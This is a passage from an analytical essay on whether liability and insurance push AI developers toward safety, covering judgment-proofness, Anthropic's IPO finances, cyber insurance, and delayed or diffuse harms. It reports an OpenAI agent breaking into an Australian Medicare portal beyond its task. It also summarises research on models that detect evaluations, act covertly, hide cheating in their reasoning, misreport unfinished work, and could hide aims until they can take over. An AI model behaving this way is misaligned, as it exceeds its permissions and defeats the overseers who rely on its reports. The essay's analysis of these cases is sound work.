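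Insurers also do better when they specialize. Nuclear insurers employ engineers, inspect power plants and set premiums according to what they find. Trout is especially hopeful about mutuals, insurers owned by their own customers, because the owners gain from every accident they prevent. Long delays between exposure and lawsuits make all of this harder. Asbestos lawsuits came decades after the exposure, too late for premiums to change the behaviour that had caused the harm.

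The AI insurance market of late 2026 meets few of these conditions. The policies are small, the buyers are mostly deployers, several sellers compete, and most American claims depend on proving negligence or something close to it. Trout agrees that the market won't discipline developers by itself, so he wants compulsory insurance for catastrophes. The largest technology companies can also insure themselves through a *captive*, a subsidiary that covers only its parent. A captive might satisfy a customer that asks for proof of insurance, but it provides little independent scrutiny of its parent.

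In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Abraham and Schwarcz doubt that insurers regulate well even in better conditions, partly because of competition. If an insurer spends millions learning which safeguards work, its customers become safer, and rivals can then offer them a lower premium without paying for the research. Insurers also underprice risks to win business, and some teach customers to satisfy checklists rather than reduce risk. But Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialized insurers can be quite effective, so their disagreement with Trout is largely about how often the right conditions occur.

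### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, since it also covers fast-changing software that many companies share. It has done well as a business. Insurers typically aim to pay out 40% to 60% of premiums in claims, a share called the loss ratio. In 2017, the NotPetya cyberattack caused about $3 billion in insured losses worldwide, yet American cyber insurers had a loss ratio of only 32.4%. Losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to people working from home on poorly protected computers during the pandemic. Insurers quickly raised their prices, and loss ratios and premiums later fell back.

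These profits don't show that insurers made their customers more secure, because insurers also stayed profitable by setting low coverage limits and excluding many catastrophes. They could predict their total losses from their customers' size and industry without knowing which customers were careful.

Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that insurers never learned to price the security of individual companies well and will find AI even harder to price. If they are right, a developer that drops a safeguard won't see its premium change.

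Trout accepts much of this but thinks crude prices still help. If premiums rise with the number of agents a company runs, the company has a reason to run fewer, even if running them carefully doesn't lower its premiums. Trout also argues that cyber insurers have improved. They once relied on yearly questionnaires but now scan customers' systems continuously, and many refuse to insure companies without protections such as a second proof of identity at login.

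It is unclear how well those protections would work against AI failures. Companies often give their agents access that an attacker would have to break in to get. According to Hinton, Kenneally claims that standard cyber controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents. Her company would benefit if insurers believed this, but a login check would plausibly do little to stop an agent that already has the password.

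Cyber insurance has also sometimes made it harder to learn from failures. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people in the industry for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. They found that the lawyers who manage the response to a breach, whom the insurer often chooses, may stop investigators from writing down what went wrong, because a victim could use the report in court. This reduces the company's risk of paying damages but makes it more likely to be hacked again. An AI developer's insurer could have the same motive to avoid a written report after an incident like the Hugging Face breach.

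Threatening to withdraw cover could have a similar effect. David Sacks, who sits on a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurance could help enforce the voluntary safety agreement that leading AI companies signed in September 2026. If executives ignored a problem that an employee had reported internally, their insurer might refuse to protect them from lawsuits, Hindustan Times reports. This would encourage executives to fix the problems they hear about, but it might also encourage them to avoid learning about problems.

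### Why driverless cars are easier to insure

Insurers can measure a driverless car's safety much as they measure a human driver's. Luigi Di Lillo of Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, wrote *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024) with colleagues there and at the robotaxi company Waymo. They compared claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles with the number human drivers would have caused over the same distance, which they estimated from more than 500,000 claims.

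| Type of claim | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | −88% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | −92% |

Waymo helped to write the study and profits from the result, but an insurer would have lost money by exaggerating it. The gap is far too large to be due to chance. An insurer with these figures could charge Waymo much less than it would charge a careless rival of Waymo's. Unlike most discounts for safeguards, this one wouldn't require anyone to understand how the software works.

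Most uses of AI lack what made the comparison possible. Cars can be compared by the mile, but there is no standard unit of work for an agent that answers emails one day and rewrites a database the next. A crash does immediate harm and usually leads to a claim, whereas people don't file claims when a chatbot's flattery leads them to make a bad decision. There are also decades of records on human drivers to use as a baseline.

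Even for cars, claims provide little evidence about the rarest harms. About one person dies per 80 million miles driven on American roads, so human drivers would probably have killed nobody in 25 million miles. Waymo has since used crash reports instead of claims, and reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles. A developer can't collect this kind of evidence about a catastrophe that must not happen even once.

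### Do exclusions make companies more careful?

An exclusion removes the moral hazard that insurance creates. If the retailer's insurer excludes AI, the retailer bears the whole expected loss again, so it makes sense to spend $30,000 to reduce that loss by $50,000. An exclusion can encourage as much care as a policy with a discount that fully reflects the reduced risk, and more than a policy with a flat premium.

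This works only for companies that could pay for the harm. A retailer with $2 million in assets can't lose more than that, so halving the 1% risk saves it only $10,000 in expected losses, and it skips the approvals.

| Insurance | Retailer that could pay $10 million | Retailer with only $2 million | What the victims of a $10 million loss receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with a $50,000 discount for approvals | Adds approvals | Adds approvals | $10 million |
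| Policy with a flat premium | Skips approvals | Skips approvals | $10 million |
| AI exclusion | Adds approvals | Skips approvals | $10 million from the first retailer, at most $2 million from the second |

The smaller retailer has little reason to buy the good policy, because the premium is far more than it could expect to lose. It might buy one if a lender or an important customer insisted. Exclusions also remove the insurer's inspections, which matter most for companies that don't know their own risks. A small business may not know what permissions its agent has until an insurer asks.

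A sudden wave of exclusions could stop some uses of AI. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers lost $32.5 billion and quickly limited or withdrew terrorism cover. Trout says that major construction projects stalled because banks wouldn't lend without this cover, until the government stepped in. An AI disaster could cause the same reaction, and careful companies would lose their cover along with careless ones. Before any such disaster, exclusions may push deployers to ask developers for indemnities, and victims who can't collect from an uninsured deployer will have more reason to sue the developer.

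## Can any developer pay for a catastrophe?

The retailer with $2 million in assets skipped a $30,000 precaution because it couldn't lose more than it owned. An AI developer with billions of dollars is in the same position if the harm is large enough. A company is *judgment-proof* if it can't pay the damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed how this limit affects people and companies that might cause accidents. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that costs $100,000 like one that costs $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

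Shavell's main business example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million. It might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it can't lose more than its $100 million. Once the plant is running, the utility might also spend too little on safety.

### A safeguard that nobody buys

Suppose an AI model has a 1 in 10,000 chance (p) each year of causing $10 trillion in harm (H), and a safeguard costing $300 million a year would remove this danger. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so society should buy the safeguard. But a developer that can't lose more than its assets (A) faces an expected penalty of only p × A a year, even if a court would certainly hold it liable for everything. The share of the harm it pays for (s) is at most A ÷ H.

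| What the developer could lose (A) | Share borne (s) | Expected yearly penalty | Buys the $300 million safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130 billion | 1.3% | $13 million | No |
| $1 trillion | 10% | $100 million | No |
| $3 trillion | 30% | $300 million | Indifferent |
| $10 trillion | 100% | $1 billion | Yes |

Whether a developer would buy the safeguard depends on the probability of a catastrophe. If the chance were 1 in 1,000 a year, the developer with $1 trillion would expect to lose $1 billion a year and would buy it, while the one with $130 billion still wouldn't. But society should then be willing to spend up to $10 billion a year, and neither developer would spend nearly that much.

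Most safety work reduces a danger without removing it. Suppose that doubling the yearly spending on safety halves the chance of the catastrophe, and that spending $1 billion brings it down to 1 in 10,000. For society, $1 billion is then exactly the right amount, because one more dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected harm. The developer instead chooses its spending, x, to minimize

x + p(x) × A

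where p(x) is the chance of catastrophe that remains. With $1 trillion to lose, it would spend $316 million a year and leave a chance of about 1 in 3,200. With $130 billion, it would spend $114 million and leave a chance of about 1 in 1,100.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if harm occurs, whereas under strict liability care only makes it less likely that the company will have to pay. If courts treated spending $1 billion a year as reasonable care in this example, a developer would spend that much once it had $2.5 trillion to lose, compared with $10 trillion under strict liability. A developer with $1 trillion would still do better to be negligent, because it would spend $316 million a year on care and expect to lose another $316 million in liability, for a total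 of $632 million instead of $1 billion.

Limited assets can in theory make a company *too* careful, because the money it spends on safety is money that victims might otherwise take. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that this hardly matters for rare disasters. It would in effect make the $300 million safeguard only $30,000 cheaper, or one ten-thousandth of its price. Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci and Gerrit De Geest argue in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (2006) that limited assets can't make a company too careful if its precautions only limit the size of the harm.

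There is evidence of the judgment-proof problem in other industries. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) examines Texas oil and gas producers after the state began requiring them to post a bond or similar security against environmental damage. Some small producers, often those with poor environmental records, left the business, and pollution fell sharply. The largest producers, which already had plenty to lose, didn't change their output.

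### What Anthropic could lose

The first two rows of the table are close to real figures for Anthropic in 2026. According to its prospectus, which thezvi quotes, the company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, or about $132 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported in October that Anthropic's value was likely to exceed $1 trillion.

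Both figures soon rose. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*, the company sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each in November, raising about $79 billion before costs. Adding this to the June total gives $211 billion. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) put the company's market value at about $2 trillion after the first day of trading.

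Market value is the better figure for judging Anthropic's incentives, because it is the most that the owners could lose. At a market value of $2 trillion, the expected penalty is $200 million a year, still $100 million less than the safeguard costs. But victims couldn't collect $2 trillion, because most of that value comes from expected future profits, which a catastrophe might destroy.

Victims might not get all the cash either. Anews reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion on computing power and infrastructure. Suppose it caused $200 billion of harm, which it could just about pay from $211 billion in cash. If it went bankrupt and its suppliers could claim the full $895 billion on equal terms with the victims, everyone would get about 19 cents on the dollar, so the victims would receive about $39 billion. That is close to the worst case, since suppliers could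 reduce their claims by selling some of the computing power to other companies, and investors might rescue Anthropic before it failed.

The biggest technology companies come closer to having enough at stake. Microsoft was worth more than $3 trillion in mid-2025, so it would buy the $300 million safeguard if the catastrophe would wipe it out. But even a company worth $4 trillion wouldn't buy a safeguard that cost $500 million, even though society should want that one too.

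### More than insurers can cover

Insurance could increase the amount a developer can pay, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. If the cash Anthropic held in June were all it could lose, nearly 99% of a fair premium for $10 trillion of coverage would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

Insurers could not sell a developer that much cover anyway. National Law Review quotes Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe, which looks realistic. Trout thinks the most cover any company can buy, across all its policies, is about $20 billion. He estimates that all American property and liability insurers together have around $1.1 trillion in spare capital. Using all of it would pay for 11% of the $10 trillion and leave nothing for claims from hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

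A $20 billion policy wouldn't make the safeguard worth buying either. The insurer would expect to pay out $2 million a year for this catastrophe. Even if it distrusted its estimate and charged 100 times that, the premium would be $200 million, so no discount could cover a $300 million safeguard.

Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's existing insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, a much smaller bill than a catastrophe would bring. The prospectus also discloses indemnities with no cap, but Anthropic can't pay out more than it is worth.

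### Could a developer survive a $20 billion bill?

Trout asks whether the leading developers could pay $20 billion, the most that insurers might cover. In mid-2025, he thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily do so. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere might go bankrupt, because most of their value lay in software, brands and skilled employees who could leave at any time. He found OpenAI hard to judge, since its investors might either rescue it or rush to sell. He thought Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, might also need new money from investors to survive.

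This worry no longer applies to Anthropic. A $20 billion bill would take about 15% of the cash and investments it had in June 2026, and is a little more than its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. Trout concludes that judgment-proofness isn't the main problem with developers' incentives. For harms of this size, his case is stronger now than when he made it, but it doesn't extend to harms 500 times larger.

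Trout supports his conclusion with a thought experiment in which OpenAI and xAI have to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently, and infers that something other than a lack of assets must be driving them. But Shavell's theory also predicts little change for the largest harms. In the $10 trillion example, putting another $80 billion at risk adds only $8 million a year to the expected penalty. The thought experiment doesn't show what Altman and Musk would do if they had the whole $10 trillion at stake.

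### The race for market share

Trout expects competition to weaken developers' caution more than a lack of assets does. Preventing a rare catastrophe wins a developer few customers compared with fixing frequent faults, such as invented facts. A startup that loses money and depends on investors is also more likely to fail because it grew too slowly than because it caused a disaster, so even the need to survive gives it a reason to hurry.

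Trout's evidence for neglect includes press reports that developers rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after release. OpenAI also disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman AI. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer said it should have "much more" priority when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, which he takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are the most neglected. The survey is weak evidence because it records researchers' opinions, not what developers spend.

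A rough calculation supports his claim about the race. Suppose the safeguard slows a $1 trillion developer enough to add one percentage point a year to its chance of losing the race and nearly all its value. This costs the developer $10 billion a year on average, 100 times the $100 million it expects to lose from the catastrophe. A $2 trillion developer would lose twice as much from either the race or the catastrophe, so making developers richer doesn't change the comparison. Even if the $1 trillion developer had to pay the full $10 trillion, its expected penalty would be only $1 billion, so it would still skip the safeguard.

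*Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges this pressure in its prospectus, warning that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position. thezvi concludes from the same document that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. But when the shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure its systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, Anews reports. Investors will see whether he keeps that promise if a rival pulls ahead while Anthropic is still testing.

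### Other reasons to be careful

Executives and owners would suffer in a catastrophe too. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* estimated that each of the company's seven founders would keep shares worth more than $18 billion. A 1 in 10,000 annual chance of losing $18 billion is an expected loss of $1.8 million a year for each founder, but the company's $200 million expected penalty already includes this. Executives, owners and other employees would also be risking their lives. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and if each valued their own life at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, their combined expected loss would be $5.3 million a year. Even with this added to the company's expected penalty, the total is about $95 million too low to justify the safeguard.

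Growth makes a bigger difference. When Anthropic was worth $60 billion, its expected penalty in this example would have been $6 million a year. At $2 trillion, it is $200 million, and if the company's value rose by another 50%, the penalty would reach the break-even point. Using market value largely answers Trout's objection that Shavell's theory ignores future profits, because share prices include the profits investors expect. But a more valuable company also has more to lose from falling behind, and its models may by then be capable of more harm.

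Reputational damage adds to a developer's penalty for an accident only if the company survives, because a company bankrupted by a catastrophe has no future sales to lose.

Conviction could do more, because a developer's leaders may care about losses the company wouldn't bear. If the leaders of a $2 trillion developer cared at least an eighth as much about a dollar lost by strangers as about a dollar lost by the company, the safeguard would be worth buying. At $1 trillion, they would have to care a little over a fifth as much. Anthropic's founders are unusually free to act on their convictions because, thezvi explains, they hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Amodei also takes the danger seriously, having put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan.

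But someone with this belief may decide that the safest plan is to win before a less careful rival does. Trout lists the belief that the winner will decide humanity's fate as one cause of the race. In the race example, even leaders who cared about strangers' losses as much as their own would weigh $1 billion of expected harm against a $10 billion expected loss to their company. They would buy the safeguard only if they didn't much mind another company winning.

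### When nobody is left to sue

If AI killed everyone, there would be no surviving victims to bring a claim, no court to hear it and no insurer to pay it. The $10 trillion in the example would also be far too low. Even at $1 million per life, eight billion deaths would be a loss of $8,000 trillion, not counting future generations. A developer worth $2 trillion could pay 0.025% of that.

Investors wouldn't penalize the developer either. Bonds are normally safer than shares because bondholders get paid first. But thezvi points out that if Anthropic's AI kills everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically". Government bonds, cash and shares in the most careful rival would do no better, so investors can't escape the loss by avoiding a reckless developer. If recklessness would earn a developer 1% more in every future in which people survive, its shares are worth 1% more today, however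 likely extinction is.

Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that they ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available. They may not have believed the warning, but even an investor who did would have had no financial reason to invest elsewhere.

Trout agrees that nobody can insure against extinction, but he expects work that prevents smaller catastrophes to make extinction less likely too, as long as the two have similar causes. Suppose that the $300 million safeguard also removes a 2% yearly chance of a $20 billion accident. A developer that can pay for the accident saves $400 million a year on average, so it buys the safeguard for that reason alone, at least if the delay doesn't hurt it in the race. Better barriers around agents in testing might be such a safeguard, because they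 could stop both a small break-in and a disastrous one. This link between small and large catastrophes is also why some legal scholars want courts to award extra damages for near misses. The link is much weaker for a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over, because there might be no smaller accident first.

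## What happens to harms that are delayed, spread thin or hidden?

Even a developer with $200 billion in the bank can avoid paying for a harm it could afford, if the harm takes decades to appear, costs each victim only a few dollars, or is never noticed by anyone.

### Bills that arrive late

Some harm from AI could take years to show. A coding agent might leave a security hole that criminals find a decade later. Children who confide in flattering chatbots might grow up worse at getting on with people, though nobody will know for a long time.

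A company gives a future cost less weight than the same cost today, because it can earn a return on its money in the meantime. Economists call this *discounting*. If a company expects to earn r a year on its money, a cost C that falls due in t years has a present value of

C ÷ (1 + r)^t

Suppose a developer will owe $1 billion in damages in 15 years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is equivalent to owing $239 million today. If there is only a one-in-five chance that anyone will trace the harm to the developer, the expected liability falls to $48 million, so the developer wouldn't spend $50 million now to prevent the harm.

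Discounting isn't a mistake in itself, since a developer that set aside $239 million and earned 10% a year on it would have the full $1 billion when the payment came due. But investors demand returns like 10% for risking their money, and that is a high rate to apply to other people's injuries. Governments often use a rate nearer 3% when they weigh long-term harm to the public.

| Years until the $1 billion bill | Weight today at 3% | Weight at 10% | Weight at 10%, with a one-in-five chance of tracing |
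|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $863 million | $621 million | $124 million |
| 15 | $642 million | $239 million | $48 million |
| 30 | $412 million | $57 million | $11 million |

If 3% is the right discount rate for the public, the developer's share of the harm (s) is about 14% when it pays after five years, 7% after 15, and less than 3% after 30.

Time limits on lawsuits can spare a company from paying anything for harms that surface late. In most American states, an injured person has a few years to sue, starting when they discover the injury or should have discovered it. Some states add an absolute deadline that runs from the sale of the product. In Texas, it is usually 15 years. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive allows three years from discovery, with an absolute deadline of 10 years after the product went on sale, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial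 change to the product resets the absolute deadline, which could help victims of AI models that developers keep updating. But by the time a victim sues, the developer may have retired the model and deleted the conversations needed as evidence.

The people who made the decision may also have left by the time the harm appears. An executive who drops a safeguard this year can collect a bonus next year and be working elsewhere in five years. Venture capital funds usually aim to return their investors' money within about ten years, so a bill that arrives in year 15 falls on later owners. If buyers expect the bill, selling early should not protect an owner, because they will pay less for the shares. But buyers tend not to know about harms that take decades to appear.

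American asbestos companies put off paying for the harm they caused for almost half a century. In 1935, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, another manufacturer, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Asbestos dust scars the lungs and causes mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. Workers didn't start winning important cases against manufacturers until the early 1970s. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, facing about 16,500 lawsuits. At a 10% discount rate, a dollar of damages due in 1982 would have been worth roughly one cent to a manager in 1935.

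Stephen Carroll and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, estimated in *Asbestos Litigation* (2005) that companies and their insurers had spent about $70 billion by the end of 2002 on asbestos claims from some 730,000 people. Only about 42 cents of each dollar reached the claimants. The trust that took over Johns-Manville's debts soon ran short of money, and since 1995 it has paid victims a tenth or less of the value it assigns to their claims.

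Asbestos victims with mesothelioma could trace it to asbestos even 40 years after exposure, because hardly anything else causes the disease. An adult who struggles with friendships has no similar evidence against a chatbot they used at age 12, because such struggles have many possible causes.

### Small losses to many people

AT&T charged Vincent and Liza Concepcion $30.22 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. It isn't worth suing alone over $30, so they sued on behalf of other customers too. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court enforced a clause in their contract that made customers take their disputes to private arbitration one at a time. OpenAI has a similar clause in its terms for American consumers, but it doesn't bind people who never agreed to those terms.

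A *class action* lets a few people sue for everyone with the same complaint. If an AI shopping assistant steered ten million people towards bad deals that cost them $30 each, a class action could combine their $300 million in losses into one case large enough to interest a lawyer. But a judge first has to find that the members' claims have enough in common. Writers whose books Anthropic downloaded could point to a list of files to show this, but a chatbot gives every user different answers, so its developer can argue that each user's claim needs a separate trial.

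Even when a class wins, most of its members may never claim their money. In *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), the Federal Trade Commission found that in the typical settlement it studied, 9% of the people who received a notice made a claim. The average was 4% when larger settlements counted for more. If 4% of the shoppers claimed $30 each, a developer that paid only those who claimed would pay $12 million for a $300 million harm. Some settlements make the company pay a fixed sum regardless of how many people claim. This does more to deter the company, even if much of the money goes to lawyers or charities.

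American federal courts also reject many claims from people whom a company has put at risk but not yet harmed. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed damages for the false matches only to the 1,853 people whose reports the company had sent to other businesses. An AI model that made a deadly epidemic slightly more likely would put billions of people at risk, but they probably couldn't claim damages unless the epidemic happened.

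### Harms with many causes

Suppose 1,000 people a year in some group develop a certain mental illness, and the number rises to 1,400 because the group starts using a chatbot. Nobody can tell which 400 cases the chatbot caused, so the chance that it caused any one patient's illness is 400 in 1,400, or 29%. A civil claimant has to show that the product more likely than not caused the harm, so on these statistics every patient loses and the developer pays nothing.

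If the number rose to 2,500 instead, the chance that the chatbot caused any one patient's case would be 60%. All 2,500 could win, although the chatbot caused only 1,500 of the cases. Courts look at more than statistics, but American judges have often used a doubling of the risk as a rough threshold in cases about drugs and chemicals. A product that makes a common problem somewhat more common may stay below that threshold for years, even if the total harm is very large.

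Governments can sometimes overcome both the small losses and the mixed causes by suing over the total harm. American smokers filed hundreds of lawsuits between the 1950s and the early 1990s, and the tobacco companies paid them essentially nothing. In the 1990s, the states sued to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. They could use statistics about whole populations of patients instead of proving what had made each patient ill. In November 1998, 46 states settled for about $206 billion over 25 years, and the companies raised cigarette prices to recover much of the cost from smokers. The settlement came 48 years after researchers in Britain and the United States published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. The states' case against Meta was similar.

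Legislators can also set the damages for a small harm in advance. Clearview AI built a facial recognition system from billions of photographs copied from the internet. Few of the people pictured could show they had lost money, but an Illinois law allows at least $1,000 for each violation without proof of a loss. Clearview couldn't afford the damages it might have owed. In 2025, a federal judge approved a settlement that gave the people in the photographs a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $52 million, so they now gain if the company grows.

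Public enforcement depends on officials with limited time choosing the right case. In the United States, it also depends on which remedies the law allows. In 2021, the Supreme Court took away the Federal Trade Commission's usual way of getting courts to order refunds, though the Commission can still seek refunds by slower routes.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

Customers, courts and insurers can't respond to a failure that nobody has noticed. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

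| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
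| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | News of the breach reaches the public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach only by looking back through billions of training and evaluation runs. It then waited about four weeks before writing to a public inbox for reporting security problems, and nobody at the agency read the message for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems missed the intrusion.

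The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and officials at first rated the impact as low. But the portal's owner didn't know there was a breach to report. If OpenAI hadn't done its review, or had kept the result to itself, the breach might have cost it nothing.

Victims can have their own reasons to keep quiet. In the emails, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. The agency's head of information security planned to ask the company not to publish anything unless both sides agreed.

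Penalties that depend on exposure also make it risky for a developer to look for old failures, since failures it never finds are less likely to be exposed. In September, OpenAI's search drew "extreme concern" from a prime minister and, according to Information Age, gave the Australian government another reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Good behaviour under observation

Nobody has reported that the Medicare agent was trying to hide what it did, but a system that behaves well only when people are watching would be a more serious problem. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that reduced their emissions during official tests. On the road, some of the cars in the United States emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Buyers and regulators believed for years that the cars were clean. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed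 the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, and by 2020 the scandal had cost the company more than €30 billion.

So a company that hides a fault can face large financial losses if someone finds it. But Volkswagen was easy to blame because its engineers had added the software on purpose, and outsiders could measure the exhaust. An AI model, by contrast, might learn to behave differently under test without anyone at the developer intending or knowing it.

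AI models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and conversation records, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for people. The second *International AI Safety Report* warns that it has become more common for models to make this distinction, which makes testing before release less reliable.

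Many tests look artificial, so a model can recognize one without having bad intentions. Recognition matters if the model then acts differently. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be under evaluation, and models acted covertly less often when they thought they were being evaluated. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use. A model can also behave better when it isn't being tested, as the Anthropic model did when it stopped its attack after recognizing that the system was real.

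Commercial pressure could make hidden failures a larger share of all AI failures. Suppose that of 100 AI systems on the market, 60 are safe, 30 fail where people can see it, and 10 fail only where nobody is looking. If customers abandon the 30, the number of dangerous systems falls from 40 to 10. But every system still on sale has a clean record, so customers may give them more access and stop checking their work. An insurer that set its prices by testing the systems would offer the 10 dangerous ones the same discount as the 60 safe ones.

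The gain shrinks further if developers respond to the penalty by training away only the failures their tests catch. If 10 of the 30 visible failures became hidden and developers properly repaired the other 20, the market would have 20 dangerous systems, all with clean records.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) describes something similar in a laboratory experiment. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalized it whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated often but no longer revealed its plans. The researchers recommended that developers avoid strong penalties of this kind so that they can still use the reasoning to detect misbehavior.

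Products already on sale have a milder version of the problem. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that often make sloppy or incomplete work look finished, mostly on large tasks and on work that a program can't easily check. On very hard tasks, they commonly cheat without making this clear to the user. These are one researcher's impressions, but they are what one would expect if training mainly corrected failures that somebody could detect.

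### Would customers demand proof of no hidden aims?

A developer might win business by proving that its AI has no hidden aims. Tom Davidson raised this possibility in a discussion of Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note he wrote with Rose Hadshar about whether to merge the West's most advanced AI projects. If only one developer could show that its AI was aligned, meaning that it really pursued the goals it was supposed to, rivals would be at a disadvantage.

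A commenter who wanted fewer projects doubted that this would matter much. They compared it to companies' environmental and social records, which seem to have only a small effect on what consumers buy. Hardly any customers seemed to care when OpenAI lost its safety team. The commenter also expected the proof to be so complicated that fewer than 500 people, and perhaps nobody, could check it.

Davidson replied that customers don't personally benefit from a supplier's good environmental record, but they would benefit from an AI that wasn't working against them. He said customers are indifferent to OpenAI's safety team because they "currently have no selfish reason to care". He also thought a few experts would be enough, because everyone else could rely on a regulator or a government AI institute. Davidson accepted that customers had no reason to pay yet, so the disagreement was about whether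 they would get one in time.

The two returned to the question after OpenAI released o3, which was very capable but sometimes lied about its work. The commenter was now somewhat more convinced that people would complain about such models but use them anyway, and admitted switching to them too. Davidson agreed that this was evidence against his view. The commenter added that a model with hidden aims would probably behave well in everyday use, so customers would have no bad experiences to learn from. Davidson replied that customers might still worry about an AI that would steal from them on rare occasions, especially if researchers had caught similar systems carrying out such plans in the lab.

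Customers seem to have a selfish reason to care whether an AI is safe, but it may be weak. Suppose a bank thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its AI will betray it and cost it $1 billion. Proof that this couldn't happen is worth $100,000 a year to the bank. If a rival model without the proof saves the bank an extra $1 million a year in programmers' time, the bank will buy the rival. No developer can offer such proof yet, so customers can't choose a model that has it.

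### Would clumsy deception give a warning?

A more hopeful argument is that AI systems will try to deceive people before they are good at it, so someone will catch the early attempts. Customers will then become suspicious, and developers will have to show that their systems are honest before anyone trusts them with more responsibility. Some evidence supports this. Researchers have caught models cheating and acting covertly in tests, and the breach of Hugging Face led some boards to ask suppliers for proof of containment.

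The argument assumes that the ability to deceive improves gradually, with a clumsy stage first, and that people keep checking. Companies check the work of unreliable AI because the results would otherwise be unusable. As AI makes fewer ordinary mistakes, the checks catch less but cost the same, so companies are likely to cut back on them just as any deception becomes more skilful.

People also have to draw the right lesson from an incident. If an agent breaks into a computer system, a company may conclude that it needs better passwords, and a government may write new cybersecurity rules. Neither response helps anyone choose an AI without hidden aims. A developer can also stop a model's visible deception without finding out why the model was deceptive.

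Finally, clumsy misconduct is caught only if it happens where someone will notice it. The Medicare agent left enough evidence for OpenAI to reconstruct its actions later, but the agency it broke into learned of the breach only 83 days afterward, when OpenAI reported it.

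## Could the law make developers bear more of the risk?

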